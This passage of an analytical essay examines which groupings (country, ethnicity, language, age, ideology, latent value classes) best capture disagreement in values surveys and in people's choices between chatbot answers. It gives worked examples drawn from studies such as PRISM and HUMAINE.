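Researchers can also start from people's answers and look for the groups that fit them best. *Endogenous Partitions* does this with WVS data from 81 countries, dividing each population so that members of a group answer as similarly as possible. This reduced differences within groups about ten times as much as splitting people by a trait such as gender. The comparison favours the fitted groups, because groups built to fit a set of answers will nearly always fit those answers better than groups defined in advance. The study also reports that the groups in the United States differed mainly in their religious and moral values.

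### Ethnic groups differ little on average

*Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity* (Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg, 2015) tested the common assumption that a country with many ethnic groups must have deep disagreements about values, with data from 76 countries in the WVS and its European counterpart. It used the same kind of index as White and colleagues, but compared ethnic groups inside each country.

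On average, differences between a country's ethnic groups accounted for only 1.2% of the diversity in survey answers. Differences between countries accounted for 7.4%, about six times as much. Even in India, where ethnic groups differed most, their differences accounted for 5.9%.

If two groups of equal size are equally far above and below 50% on a yes/no question, a share of 1.2% means a gap of 11 percentage points between them, such as 55.5% against 44.5%. India's 5.9% means a gap of 24 points, and the 7.4% for countries means 27.

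Adding ethnicity to nation would therefore capture little more of the disagreement. If 7.4% of the world's diversity lies between countries and 1.2% of the remaining diversity lies between ethnic groups, grouping people by both captures about 8.5%.

The true figure for ethnicity may be lower still, because the formula Desmet and colleagues used does not subtract differences that arise by chance. Even if all ethnic groups had the same average view, their averages in a sample would differ. On a yes/no question, chance alone would make the between-group share of the variance about (number of groups − 1) / (number of respondents − 1). In Zambia, respondents spoke 18 languages at home, and Desmet and colleagues treated each language as an ethnic group. With 1,500 respondents, roughly the average per country, chance would produce a share of 1.1%. The effect is negligible in a country with three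 or four groups. It also hardly affects the comparison between countries, because each country has far more respondents than a single ethnic group does.

Chance can't explain everything, however. Desmet and colleagues also tested, question by question and country by country, whether ethnicity helped predict answers once they knew a person's age, sex, education and income. If ethnicity made no difference, about 5% of the tests would have come out positive. In fact 43% did. Even so, the four other characteristics together explained only 2.7% of the variance in answers, and adding ethnicity raised this to 4.1%. Results varied by region:

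| Region | Tests in which ethnicity predicted answers | Extra variance that ethnicity explained |
|---|---|---|
| South Asia | 67% | 3.5% |
| East and Southeast Asia | 63% | 2.5% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 62% | 1.9% |
| Canada and the United States | 51% | 0.9% |
| Western and Southern Europe | 31% | 0.8% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 17% | 0.7% |

"Ethnicity" means different things in different rows. The WVS classifies over 99% of Zambians as Black, so race can explain almost none of the differences among them, and Desmet and colleagues used language instead. They used racial categories in Venezuela because every respondent there spoke Spanish. They suggest that ethnicity may predict so little in Latin America because people of different races there mostly share a language and a religion. If so, a developer who samples by race in Brazil or Venezuela would probably capture less disagreement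 about values than one who samples by home language in Zambia.

Ethnic categories can also be too fine. In a separate analysis of Afrobarometer data, ethnicity predicted answers to 91% of questions in Nigeria but only 10% in Lesotho. The survey's "ethnic groups" in Lesotho are clans of a single people, the Sotho, who make up nearly the whole population.

A country's ethnic diversity is also a poor guide to how much its people disagree. Desmet and colleagues measured cultural diversity as the chance that two random people from a country answer a random question differently, and found that its correlation with ethnic diversity was only −0.03. Egypt and Pakistan have high ethnic diversity but low diversity of values, while Germany and South Korea show the reverse. A developer who spends more on recruiting in ethnically mixed countries to find more disagreement will often choose the wrong countries.

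### Small ethnic differences can still matter for conflict

Desmet and colleagues did not conclude that ethnic differences in values are unimportant. They proposed a simple model in which people feel antagonism when the rest of society agrees with them less often than their own group does. For one person and one question,

antagonism = (share of own group who agree − share of society who agree) / share of society who agree

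If a society consists of two groups of equal size, and 60% of the first and 40% of the second say yes, the society splits evenly. Someone in the first group who says yes has an antagonism of (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.2. Someone in the same group who says no has an antagonism of (0.4 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −0.2, because that person finds more agreement outside the group than inside it. The group's average is therefore 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × (−0.2) = 0.04. The second group has the same average, with yes and no reversed. The CFST for these two groups is also 0.04, and the two measures are always equal on yes/no questions.

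In this model, disagreement within an ethnic group produces no hostility towards other groups. Only disagreement that lines up with ethnicity does.

They then compared this measure of overlap with records of civil wars between 1945 and 1999. On average, a country had a 14.2% chance of being in a civil conflict in a given year. An increase of one standard deviation in overlap was associated with a rise of 2.2 percentage points in that chance. Ethnic diversity by itself had no detectable effect. Greater diversity of values was associated with slightly less conflict, perhaps because it is a sign of a tolerant society.

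War could have driven groups' values apart rather than the reverse, especially since the survey answers date from 1981 to 2008, after many of the wars. Desmet and colleagues found that the relationship held when they restricted the analysis to questions on which the diversity of answers had stayed stable over time, to conflicts after 1970, or to respondents born before 1950. This makes reverse causation less likely but doesn't rule it out. On a smaller scale, *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* describes a study by Handley and Mathew of four pastoralist ethnic groups in Kenya, in which groups further apart on CFST cooperated less with each other.

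A developer could reasonably stop using ethnicity to predict what users want and still check whether a model treats ethnic groups differently. In a country where values correlate with ethnicity, an AI that consistently sides with the majority's view also sides with one ethnic group, and people may see it that way even if the average gap is only 11 points.

### One language, many countries

One problem with grouping people by language is that a single language, such as Arabic or Spanish, can span many countries. Grouping its speakers together discards the differences between those countries, and when values surveys are used to compare nation with religion and ethnicity, the differences between countries are the largest.

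Pooling by language also favours the biggest countries. If a developer weights countries by their number of native speakers, a few big countries make up most of the "Spanish" average. Mexico accounts for about a quarter of it and Uruguay for less than 1%. A separate national sample, even a small one, would represent Uruguayans better.

Grouping people by a second language can also hide class. Indians or Nigerians who write in English are likely to be better educated and more urban than those who can't, so a developer who recruits only English-speaking annotators in India won't get a cross-section of Indians.

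Language also tends to correlate with ancestry and religion. *Ancestry, Language and Culture* starts from the hypothesis that more closely related populations speak more similar languages. Comparing Arabic speakers with Spanish speakers therefore largely means comparing Muslims with Catholics, and the Middle East with Latin America. To find out whether values differ by language itself, researchers need a place where people speak different languages but are otherwise similar.

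### One country, many languages: the Swiss border

Switzerland is such a place, and it also illustrates the second problem, that one country can have several languages. A fairly sharp line, which the Swiss call the *Röstigraben*, separates its German speakers from its speakers of Romance languages, mainly French and Italian. In some places the line runs through a canton, so people on either side live under the same cantonal government. Economists compare people living close to the line, where a sudden change in behaviour is hard to attribute to laws or the economy.

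People on the two sides of the language border vote differently. *The Demand for Social Insurance* (Eugster, Lalive and colleagues, 2011) found that Romance speakers were substantially more in favour of expanding public insurance against risks to health and work, even though actual levels of insurance were identical on both sides. *Culture, Work Attitudes, and Job Search*, by Eugster and colleagues, reports that attitudes to work also differ across the border, in both surveys and voting results.

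German and Romance speakers on either side of the Swiss language border also behave differently. Brügger, Lalive and Zweimüller (2009), in *Does Culture Affect Unemployment?*, report that Romance speakers stay unemployed about 20% longer than German speakers, and attribute the difference to culture. The title of Faessler, Lalive and Efferson (2024), *How culture shapes choices related to fertility and mortality*, refers to "causal evidence" from the same border.

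The unemployment result is especially useful because, unlike a gap in survey answers, it can't come from how a question was translated. It doesn't measure values directly, since people may search longer for other reasons, such as having friends who know of fewer jobs, but it is consistent with the voting results.

A national average for Switzerland hides this difference. YouGov-style quotas for age, gender and education would not fix that, because French and German speakers can match on all three. A developer who wants to represent Switzerland should at least set quotas for language region. This is a reason to use language to group people within the country, but not to merge French-speaking Swiss with French speakers in Senegal or Quebec, whose institutions and incomes are different.

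The studies also raise doubts about using an individual's language as a label. Brügger and colleagues found that people's neighbours and peers mattered more than what their parents passed on. If this holds more widely, a German speaker who has lived for years in Lausanne may resemble the French speakers there. A chatbot that sees only a prompt in German would then put that person in the wrong group, whereas a developer who recruited people by place of residence would not.

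## Age and political ideology as dividing lines within countries

People who share a country, language and religion can still differ in their views by age and political ideology. In American surveys, opinions now differ more by political label than they did fifty years ago, and less by age. Both groupings are also less stable than they look, because everyone ages and many people choose their politics to fit their opinions.

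### Two measures of the same American divides

The General Social Survey (GSS) has asked Americans about their attitudes since 1972. In *The Cultural Divide*, Desmet and Wacziarg (2018) used it to compare eleven ways of grouping Americans. They calculated CFST, the share of diversity in answers that lies between groups, for 76 questions on subjects such as free speech, crime, sex and government spending.

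In *Coming apart?*, Bertrand and Kamenica (2020) trained a program to predict which of two groups people belonged to from their answers to 83 General Social Survey (GSS) questions, then tested it on people it hadn't seen. Both groups counted equally, so random guesses would be right 50% of the time. Their main comparison left out age and religion.

| Grouping | CFST, 1972–73 | CFST, 1996–98 | CFST, 2016 | Variance it adds to the other ten groupings, 2016 | Correct guesses, 1976 | Correct guesses, 2016 |
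|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.8% | – | – |
| Party (CFST) or ideology (guesses) | 1.6% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.0% | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Religion | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 1.9% | – | – |
| Education | 3.0% | 1.9% | 2.2% | 1.2% | 71.1% | 72.0% |
| Race | 1.2% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 80.1% | 75.4% |

None of these groupings accounts for more than 3% of the diversity in answers. On the same index, differences between countries accounted for 7.4%, though for different questions. All eleven American groupings together, including age, party, religion, education, race, income and region, explained only 15% of the variance in 2016.

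With only two parties of equal size, a share of 2.3% would mean a gap of about 15 percentage points on a typical question. The program still correctly classifies people as liberal or conservative 81% of the time because, as with nationality, it combines weak clues from dozens of answers, and because Bertrand and Kamenica left out people who called themselves moderate.

They may also have made the groups slightly too easy to tell apart. GSS questions often go to only two thirds of respondents, and the researchers filled the gaps with answers drawn from the distribution for each person's own group. This should affect the trends less, since the method was the same every year.

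The rows are harder to compare with one another. The program had data on 228 people for race and 552 for ideology, and programs usually guess better with more data. The two measures can also disagree about race, because CFST weights groups by size while the guessing test weights them equally. If 20% of a population is non-white, a given gap between white and non-white people produces only 64% of the between-group variance that it would if the groups were equal in size (0.2 × 0.8 against 0.5 × 0.5). The guessing test, or simply the size of the gap, is therefore a better guide to whether a minority thinks differently.

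Both studies found that political divisions grew, but at different times. Desmet and Wacziarg found little change in the party divide until the late 1990s and a sharp rise after 2000. Bertrand and Kamenica found that ideology was already easier to guess in 1996 (74.2%) than in 1976. The studies use different labels, and Bertrand and Kamenica's program can use combinations of a person's answers, while CFST takes each question separately. *The Cultural Divide* (2021), the published version of Desmet and Wacziarg's study, extends the data to 2018 and also reports growing divides by religion and political orientation.

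Stable averages can hide large changes by subject. The program predicted race correctly from answers about government spending 74% of the time in 1976 and 57% in 2016. Its accuracy using answers about law enforcement rose from 62% to 70%. An American developer who stopped grouping people by race because the overall gap had narrowed would miss a growing disagreement about policing.

### What it means for groups to overlap by 96%

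Another way to put groups on one scale is to ask how much their answers overlap. *A New Way to Look at the Data* did this for 22 values and attitudes among 86,272 people in 60 countries. If you draw the answers of two groups as bell curves with the same area, the overlap is the share of the area that they have in common:

overlap = 2Φ(−d/2)

Here d is the gap between the two averages, in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z. A gap of half a standard deviation leaves an overlap of 80%.

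The second column below gives the study's average overlaps. The other two are calculated from these averages, and the last column assumes two groups of equal size.

| Grouping | Average overlap between two groups | Gap between averages, in standard deviations | Share of variance between the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 96% | 0.10 | 0.3% |
| Education | 96% | 0.10 | 0.3% |
| Religion | 90% | 0.25 | 1.6% |
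| Country | 84% | 0.40 | 3.9% |

Overlap figures can look similar even when the gaps between groups differ greatly. When overlap falls from 96% to 84%, the gap between averages becomes four times as large, and the share of variance explained by the grouping becomes about sixteen times as large. The study is right that most people in any two groups give answers that are common in both, but the choice of grouping can still matter.

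The average for age is also a little misleading, because grouping people by year of birth creates neighbouring groups in a way that grouping them by country does not. The researchers divided people into ten birth-year groups and compared every pair, so the 96% includes many pairs of neighbours, such as people in their late thirties and people in their early forties.

The widest age gap was on stimulation, the value people place on adventure and excitement. People born in 1946 or earlier overlapped by only 65% with people born after 1990, so a random person from the youngest group cares more about stimulation than a random person from the oldest about 74% of the time. Some of this gap may reflect differences between countries, because young respondents come disproportionately from countries with young populations. The widest gaps between countries were much larger. On sexual morality, the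 overlap was only 6% between the least permissive country, Pakistan, and the most permissive, the Netherlands and Sweden.

All these results depend on what the survey asked. Obradovich, Özak and colleagues (2022), in *Expanding the measurement of culture with a sample of two billion humans*, tried to avoid this by using the interests that Facebook assigns to its users for advertisers. Facebook infers these from activity such as clicks, likes and downloads. The researchers recorded the share of users in each country or region with each of nearly 60,000 interests, then measured how much these shares differed between places. They used the results to study national borders, and to compare differences between a country's regions with differences between its men and women.

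Their distances between countries had a correlation of 0.54 with distances based on the World Values Survey, so the two measures are related but far from interchangeable. An interest shows what people pay attention to, but often not which side they take. Campaigners for and against abortion rights may both have "abortion" on their lists, but a developer choosing between two answers to a question about abortion needs to know who is on which side.

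Bertrand and Kamenica also guessed ideology from what Americans bought, and their accuracy stayed in the low 70s from 1994 to 2009. Someone who looked only at purchases would have concluded that liberals and conservatives weren't becoming more different, although their stated attitudes were.

### Why the cause of an age gap decides how long the data lasts

Old and young people may disagree for two reasons. People's views may change as they marry, raise children or retire, which is a life-stage effect. People born at different times may also have grown up with different views and kept them, which is a cohort effect. Events can change views at all ages at once, which researchers call a period effect. A period effect can't by itself create an age gap within one survey, since everyone answers in the same year, but it can make the results out of date.

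Suppose a developer finds in 2026 that 30% of 30-year-olds, 40% of 40-year-olds and 50% of 50-year-olds prefer a spiritual reply to a secular one when they tell a chatbot about a loss. What share of 50-year-olds will prefer the spiritual reply in 2036?

| Cause of the gap in 2026 | 50-year-olds who prefer the spiritual reply in 2036 | Label that stays accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Life stage: people become more religious as they age | 50% | Age |
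| Birth cohort: each generation grew up more secular | 40% | Year of birth |
| Life stage, plus a fall of 15 points at every age | 35% | Neither |

If the gap comes from life stage, the developer can keep using the 2026 figures for each age. If it comes from birth cohort, the figures for each age go out of date by one point a year, but the developer can correct this without new data by storing each person's year of birth. If views have changed across the whole population, neither age nor year of birth helps, and the developer has to ask people again.

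A single survey can't separate life stage from cohort, because everyone aged 50 in 2026 was born around 1976. *A New Way to Look at the Data* has this problem, so the age gap it reports in stimulation might mean that people lose their taste for adventure as they age or that recent generations have more of it. Repeated surveys help but don't fully solve the problem, because any two of age, birth year and survey year determine the third. To separate their effects, researchers have to add an assumption, for example that views stop changing with age after 30.

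Desmet and Wacziarg report that the share of Americans who called homosexual relations "always wrong" fell from a peak of 78% in 1987 to 39% by 2016. Nearly 10 points of that fall came between the 1991 and 1993 surveys. About 2% of the adult population turns over each year, as some people die and others turn 18. Even if everyone who died had said "always wrong" and none of the new adults did, turnover would explain only about four points of the two-year fall. Most of that two-year fall must therefore have come from people who changed their answers.

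Preference data collected on this subject in 1991 would have been outdated by 1993, however carefully it recorded people's ages. I think this kind of change across the whole population is the main danger for data that a developer uses for only a few years. Drift from one generation to the next adds about a point of error a year in the invented example, while a population-wide change can add several. Repeating a few of the same questions every year would be a cheap way to detect such a change.

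### Ideology partly consists of the opinions it predicts

The comparison that makes ideology look like the strongest grouping in the American data is biased in its favour. Many people call themselves conservative because they oppose abortion or want lower public spending, so using the label to predict their views on those issues is partly circular. At the extreme, grouping people by their answer to a question about abortion would account for 100% of the variance on that question without telling us anything new. Age doesn't have this advantage, because people's opinions don't determine their age.

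Bertrand and Kamenica dropped the questions about party and voting when they predicted ideology, which removes the most obvious circularity, but they kept the questions on policy and morals that give the labels much of their meaning.

CFST between parties can also rise because people change party, even if nobody changes their opinion. Suppose there are two parties of 100 people each, and 60 people in the first and 40 in the second say yes to some question. CFST is 0.04. Then 20 people who say no move from the first party to the second, and 20 who say yes move from the second to the first. Now 80 people in the first party and 20 in the second say yes, and CFST has risen ninefold to 0.36.

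Desmet and Wacziarg built a mathematical model in which people feel pressure to agree with their own group. Someone in the minority can give in or, if people can choose their group, leave for one that already agrees with them. In the model, pressure to conform drives groups further apart when people can switch. Desmet and Wacziarg cite the gradual move of conservative Southern Democrats to the Republican Party as a real example of switching. Part of the growing gap between American parties therefore comes from changes in who belongs to them, but the survey averages can't show how much.

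Ideology can still be useful for prediction. If a developer already knows that a user is conservative, it doesn't matter whether the label caused the user's opinions or came from them. It matters more whether the label predicts anything outside its own definition. In 2016, the program predicted ideology correctly 75% of the time from answers about marriage, sex and abortion, 71% from answers about government spending, and only 58% from answers about civil liberties or from those about life and trust. Ideology would therefore help a chatbot predict an American's view of abortion much more than their view of whether most people can be trusted.

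### "Left" and "right" change meaning at the border

Outside the United States, political labels such as "left-wing" often describe a different set of opinions. In the typical country, people's social and economic views are barely correlated, so two people who both call themselves left-wing may agree on little.

Duriez, van Hiel and Kossowska found a similar difference within Europe when they compared respect for authority and acceptance of inequality between groups, two attitudes that researchers associate with the right. Politically interested Belgians with more of one tended to have more of the other (a correlation of 0.24), but there was no such link among Poles (−0.03). The researchers suggested that Belgian parties had long competed along a left–right line, while in Poland one side or the other had dominated.

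In *Sharing the Same Political Ideology Yet Endorsing Different Values*, Hanel, Zarzeczna and Haddock tested how country and ideology combine, using European Social Survey data from 2014–15 for 20 European countries and Israel. Respondents placed themselves on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right). The researchers compared the 2,264 who chose 0 or 1, the 18,705 who chose 4 to 6, and the 2,262 who chose 9 or 10. Within each group, they calculated how much of the variance in answers lay between countries.

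| | Far left | Centre | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten basic values | 11% | 8% | 8% |
| Importance of power and wealth | 21% | 11% | 9% |
| Attitudes to immigrants | 21% | 12% | 11% |
| Trust in institutions | 13% | 15% | 16% |

The researchers had predicted that country would matter more at both political extremes than in the centre. On average, this was true only of the far left. In every political group, around 90% of the variance in values was among people from the same country, so grouping people by both country and politics still leaves most of the disagreement within groups.

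Left-wing respondents' views on immigration varied more by country than centrists' did, so a developer shouldn't recruit people from just one country to represent "the European left". The labels "left" and "right" still have some common meaning. Across the 21 countries, people on the far left cared less about conformity, tradition and security than people on the far right.

Hanel and colleagues also compared the political extremes with the centre within individual countries, using 13 values and attitudes in each of 21 countries. The far left was more varied than the centre in 77% of these 273 comparisons, and the far right was more varied in 74%. If this is right, a handful of annotators can represent a country's centrists better than its radicals, and a developer who wants to cover the extremes should recruit radicals in greater proportion than their share of the population.

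I'm less sure about this result than about the differences between countries. People who pick 0 or 10 for their politics may pick the ends of every scale, which would make the extremes look more varied even if their values weren't. That would also explain why the extremes were more varied in well-being, which has no obvious connection with ideology. The pattern also may not hold outside Europe. Hanel and colleagues cite a study by Ondish and Stern in which liberals and conservatives in the United States each agreed among themselves on political questions more than moderates did.

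### Sorting people by their answers

If every label leaves out most of the disagreement, an alternative is to group people by how similar their answers are. Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt did this in *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe* for 61,299 people in 33 countries, mostly with European Social Survey data from 2008–09. They centred people's ratings of the survey's 21 value descriptions so that the scores showed priorities, then looked for types of people without taking country into account.

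Their method, latent class analysis, assumes that a population contains a fixed number of hidden classes, each with its own typical answers. Within a class, one answer gives no further clue to another. The program estimates the size and typical answers of each class, and then the chance that a given person belongs to it:

P(class k, given the answers) = size of k × P(the answers, given class k) / the sum of the same product over all classes

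Suppose class A contains 60% of people, of whom 20% say yes to one question and 30% to another. Class B contains the other 40%, of whom 80% and 70% say yes. For someone who says yes to both, the product of the class's share and its two yes rates is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.036 for A and 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.224 for B. The chance that this person belongs to B is 0.224 / (0.036 + 0.224), or 86%.

Magun and colleagues settled on six classes, because a seventh did not improve the fit.

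| Class | Share of Europeans | Typical priorities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Care for others far above success and power; independence and novelty above security and tradition |
| 2 | 9% | Care for others far above success and power; security and tradition far above independence and novelty |
| 3 | 15% | Care for others far above success and power; security and tradition slightly above independence and novelty |
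| 4 | 38% | Weak priorities of every kind |
| 5 | 23% | Care for others above success and power; security and tradition above independence and novelty |
| 6 | 5% | Success and power slightly above care for others; independence and novelty above security and tradition |

All six classes appeared in all 33 countries, but in very different proportions. Class 3 contains 36% of the French and 4% of Russians. A national average would show only that the typical Russian cares less than the typical French person about the values that define class 3. The classes also show that some Russians have much the same priorities as the largest group in France, and a developer could recruit them. The method's main advantage is that it describes a country as a mixture of classes, so a developer can check whether a sample has missed one.

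The claim that every class exists in every country is weaker for the smallest classes. In Turkey, three of the six classes each contain only 1% or 2% of people. The method assigns people to classes by probability, so a few of these people could belong to a different class.

Country still matters, because the mix of classes differs between regions. Classes 1 and 3 together contain 45% of people in the Nordic countries and 41% in Western Europe, but 16% in the Mediterranean countries and 12% in the post-communist ones. Across countries, their combined share correlates with national income per head at 0.85.

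Representing the members of a group such as class 3 is harder for a developer than predicting their answers, because they don't know that they belong to it or who else does. If a chatbot treats Catholics badly, they can notice, compare experiences and complain, and bishops, charities and newspapers can speak for them. Class 3 has no organisation that a developer could consult, and no member is in a position to object if the developer misjudges what the class wants.

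The largest class, 38% of Europeans, is especially hard to represent. Its members share a tendency to rate most of the values about equally, which may partly reflect how they answer questionnaires, so it's hard to imagine what a spokesperson for them would ask for.

The classes also depend on researchers' choices that class members never see. Magun and Rudnev had earlier applied a different method to the same 21 questions and found four groups instead of six. In the later study, the researchers gave more weight to countries with more people, so the French and the Germans influenced the classes more than Icelanders. If the researchers had asked other questions, a person with the same views could have ended up in a different class. Groups that a program learns from people's choices between AI answers have the same weakness.

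A developer could get some of the benefit of statistical classes by using them only to guide recruitment, so that a French sample includes both people who put security first and people who put independence first. To learn what those people want, the developer could then consult groups they identify with, such as churches, unions or parties.

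## Which groups differ when people choose between AI answers

Values surveys ask people about topics such as divorce or immigration. Developers train models on narrower data about which answers people choose for requests such as help with a wedding toast. Two people who disagree about abortion may want the same toast, so the groups that differ most in surveys may not be the ones that differ most when choosing between answers. There is also less evidence on these choices, and the largest datasets each leave out at least one of the five groupings, most often religion or politics.

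### An early look across many countries

In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) and had them talk to 21 chat models about subjects they chose. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the person rated every answer on a slider.

The ranking of the models depended on who was rating. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, Llama 7B fell seven places among participants from Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven among those from Africa. The researchers picked these examples because they were striking, so the typical shift is smaller. The order of the top ten models also changed a good deal by chance when Kirk and colleagues drew different random samples of 100 people. Most regions in the data contain only a few countries, so a label like "Africa" suggests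 wider coverage than the data has. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026), which analyses another part of the same data, counts just one African country in it.

PRISM is better evidence that averages hide some people's preferences. In the American sample, the most popular model won only 45% of the time when people chose between it and three others. Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting panels of 100 people pick one model for everybody. Compared with representative panels, panels of white Americans tended to pick models that suited the whole population slightly better but suited non-white Americans worse. A developer who looked only at the national average would therefore have preferred the all-white panels.

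### Five countries with much the same preferences

Zhang and colleagues designed their survey of 15,000 people to find differences in values. Each person saw 20 everyday requests from a pool of 60, such as "What are some productivity hacks?", and chose one of four answers to each. The researchers had selected three of the answers to express different values. The fourth was an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 model.

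For 70% of the requests, the three selected answers varied along one of the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. The first axis runs from traditional values (religion, family, deference to authority) to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression (tolerance, environmental protection, a say in decisions). A traditional or survival answer scored 0, a balanced one 0.5, and a secular-rational or self-expression one 1. A person's position on the map comes from averaging the scores of the answers they chose.

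The United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India each had people in all four quadrants, and their distributions looked very similar. The same two axes separate countries well in the World Values Survey, where they are based on questions about subjects such as God, abortion and national pride. Zhang and colleagues suspect that countries looked alike in their study because the requests were everyday and non-political. If so, nationality is a weak guide to what people want from a chatbot for everyday requests, at least in these five countries.

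Zhang and colleagues then gave the same requests to 21 models and scored their English answers on the same axes. They report that the models matched only 41% of human preferences. To get this figure, they took the lowest score that any model received on each axis and counted the people who scored at least that high on both, so it doesn't measure how often people liked the models' answers. The other 59% were more traditional or more survival-minded than all 21 models.

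The 41% and the spread across quadrants need careful interpretation because the main analysis drops every choice of the ordinary Llama answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time. A typical American answered about seven requests on each axis (if the two were equally common), which leaves about three choices per axis to score. Someone who picked at random among the three selected answers would average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.24, so a country of people choosing at random would also fill all four quadrants. Some of the apparent disagreement must therefore be indecision, or choices made for reasons such as clarity or tone.

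The similarity between countries is harder to dismiss as noise, since about 3,000 people answered in each and random choices cancel out in an average. But the countries would also look similar if most people paid little attention to the values in the answers. The researchers' smaller, earlier study counts against this. About 200 people in each country judged answers and wrote their own, and these two axes best distinguished what people wanted.

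Countries did differ in how often people chose the ordinary answer.

| Country | Chose the ordinary Llama answer |
|---|---|
| United States | 61% |
| Italy | 53% |
| France | 51% |
| Brazil | 45% |
| India | 35% |

With the five countries weighted equally, these gaps account for about 3% of the variance in whether people chose the ordinary answer. Between the United States and India alone, they account for about 7%. The ordinary answer usually leaned towards self-expression, so values may explain part of the gap. So may translation, because the researchers wrote the answers in English and had professionals translate them. Half of the Indian participants read the answers in English and half in Hindi. Comparing the two halves would be a simple first check on whether nation or language explains the Indian figure, although Indians who prefer English also differ in other ways from those who prefer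 Hindi.

Zhang and colleagues break these choices down by country but not by age, religion or politics. Their larger dataset, Community Alignment, could help with age and politics because it records both for its 3,603 paid annotators, who made 233,319 comparisons in the same countries. Grouping people by political label would still leave many out. In France, 42% of the annotators either declined to place themselves between left and right or said they didn't think of themselves that way. In Italy, 27% placed themselves on the left and only 9% on the right, so a plain average of Italian choices would count the left about three times as heavily as the right.

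### Similar answers hide disagreement

A preference dataset can show a disagreement only if the answers on offer differ in the way that people disagree about. Suppose that x is how spiritual an answer is, and w is how much a group wants spiritual answers. The Bradley–Terry formula then becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(w × (x of A − x of B))

This table has two groups of equal size, one with w = 2 and the other with w = −2. Each group's wishes stay the same from row to row, and only the answers change.

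| How much more spiritual A is than B | First group chooses A | Second group chooses A | CFST between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 12% | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 27% | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 45% | 0.01 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

In the last row, no grouping of people by faith or anything else could reveal the disagreement, however many people took part.

Real datasets are often close to the bottom of the table. Developers usually get candidate answers by asking a model the same thing several times. When Zhang and colleagues did this with everyday requests, on average only 15% of sets of four answers included at least one traditional answer, and 30% included at least one survival answer. Asking the model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" at once raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

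Using many different models helps surprisingly little. The researchers took the conversations in PRISM, whose answers came from 21 models, and had an AI judge mark the most traditional answer in each set as the preferred one. They trained a small Llama model on these choices. A second round of judging found its new answers more traditional than its old ones only 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. With candidate answers written to be diverse, the figure was 81%. The judge wanted the same thing both times, but the first dataset gave it few chances to show it. (How such data changes a trained model is a separate subject.)

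Low between-group variance in preference data can mean that groups agree or that the answers were too similar to show a disagreement. This problem affects some groupings more than others, because models that express similar values may still differ in the length, layout and tone of their answers and in how readily they refuse. Kirk and colleagues found that people gave lower ratings to refusals and to phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". A comparison of ordinary answers will show differences between groups whose tastes in such things differ, but groups that differ over faith or authority may appear to agree.

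Answers written to differ widely have the opposite drawback, since they can reveal disagreements that users would rarely meet in practice. Developers should test ordinary answers to learn which users today's model serves badly, and widely differing answers to decide what a future model could offer.

### Age came first in the largest comparison

The clearest ranking of groupings comes from HUMAINE, a project of the research-recruitment company Prolific. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) collected judgments of 28 models from 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once. After at least three exchanges, participants chose the better model or declared a tie, both overall and on four narrower qualities.

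To compare groupings, the researchers ranked the models within each group and measured how far each model moved from its overall rank.

| Grouping | Average shift in a model's rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Politics | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

If a group's ranking had nothing to do with the overall one, the average shift among 28 models would be 9.3 places. So the age groups' rankings differ, but they are still much more alike than different. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, had one of the larger swings. It came first in the United States and second in Britain among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth and tenth among those aged 55 and over.

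Shifts in rank also exaggerate small differences in taste. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, and when several models are nearly tied, a slight preference can move one of them several places. The figures show that rankings in this study differed more by age than by politics or ethnicity, but they can't be converted into a share of variance and compared with the survey results.

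Most people belong to several groups at once, and a young American who likes Magistral may like it because of age, politics or ethnicity. Petrova and colleagues separate these with an additive model. For a given person, the lead of model A over model B is

η = (skill of A − skill of B) + (1/√3) × (adjustments for A − adjustments for B)

Each model's adjustments are the sum of three numbers, one for the person's age group, one for their ethnicity and one for their politics. The lead determines the chances of each outcome:

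P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν), P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

A larger ν makes ties more common. In an invented example, A and B are equally skilled and ν is 0.22, which gives about 10% ties. The age adjustment is 0.3 in favour of A for young people and 0.3 in favour of B for older people. The party adjustment is 0.1 in favour of A for Democrats and 0.1 in favour of B for Republicans. Ethnicity makes no difference.

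| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–34 | A wins 55%, B wins 35% | A wins 50%, B wins 40% |
| Aged 55 and over | A wins 40%, B wins 50% | A wins 35%, B wins 55% |

A scores about five points lower among Republicans than among Democrats at either age. This makes the results easy to read and lets the program use people of all ages to estimate the effect of politics, but the model can't represent a taste that only young Democrats have.

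### Does age really matter most?

The finding is surprising given values surveys, in which age groups differ little and American parties differ more than American age groups do. The two results are compatible because HUMAINE participants seldom raised topics on which the models could take a political or moral side. An AI classifier labelled 71.5% of their conversations as information seeking, and the most common subjects were health, sport, technology, cooking and the creative arts. Participants declared a tie 65% of the time on "Trust, Ethics & Safety", compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues conclude that open conversation rarely gives people the material to compare models on ethics. Such conversation would also hide any disagreement between conservatives and liberals about what ethical behaviour is.

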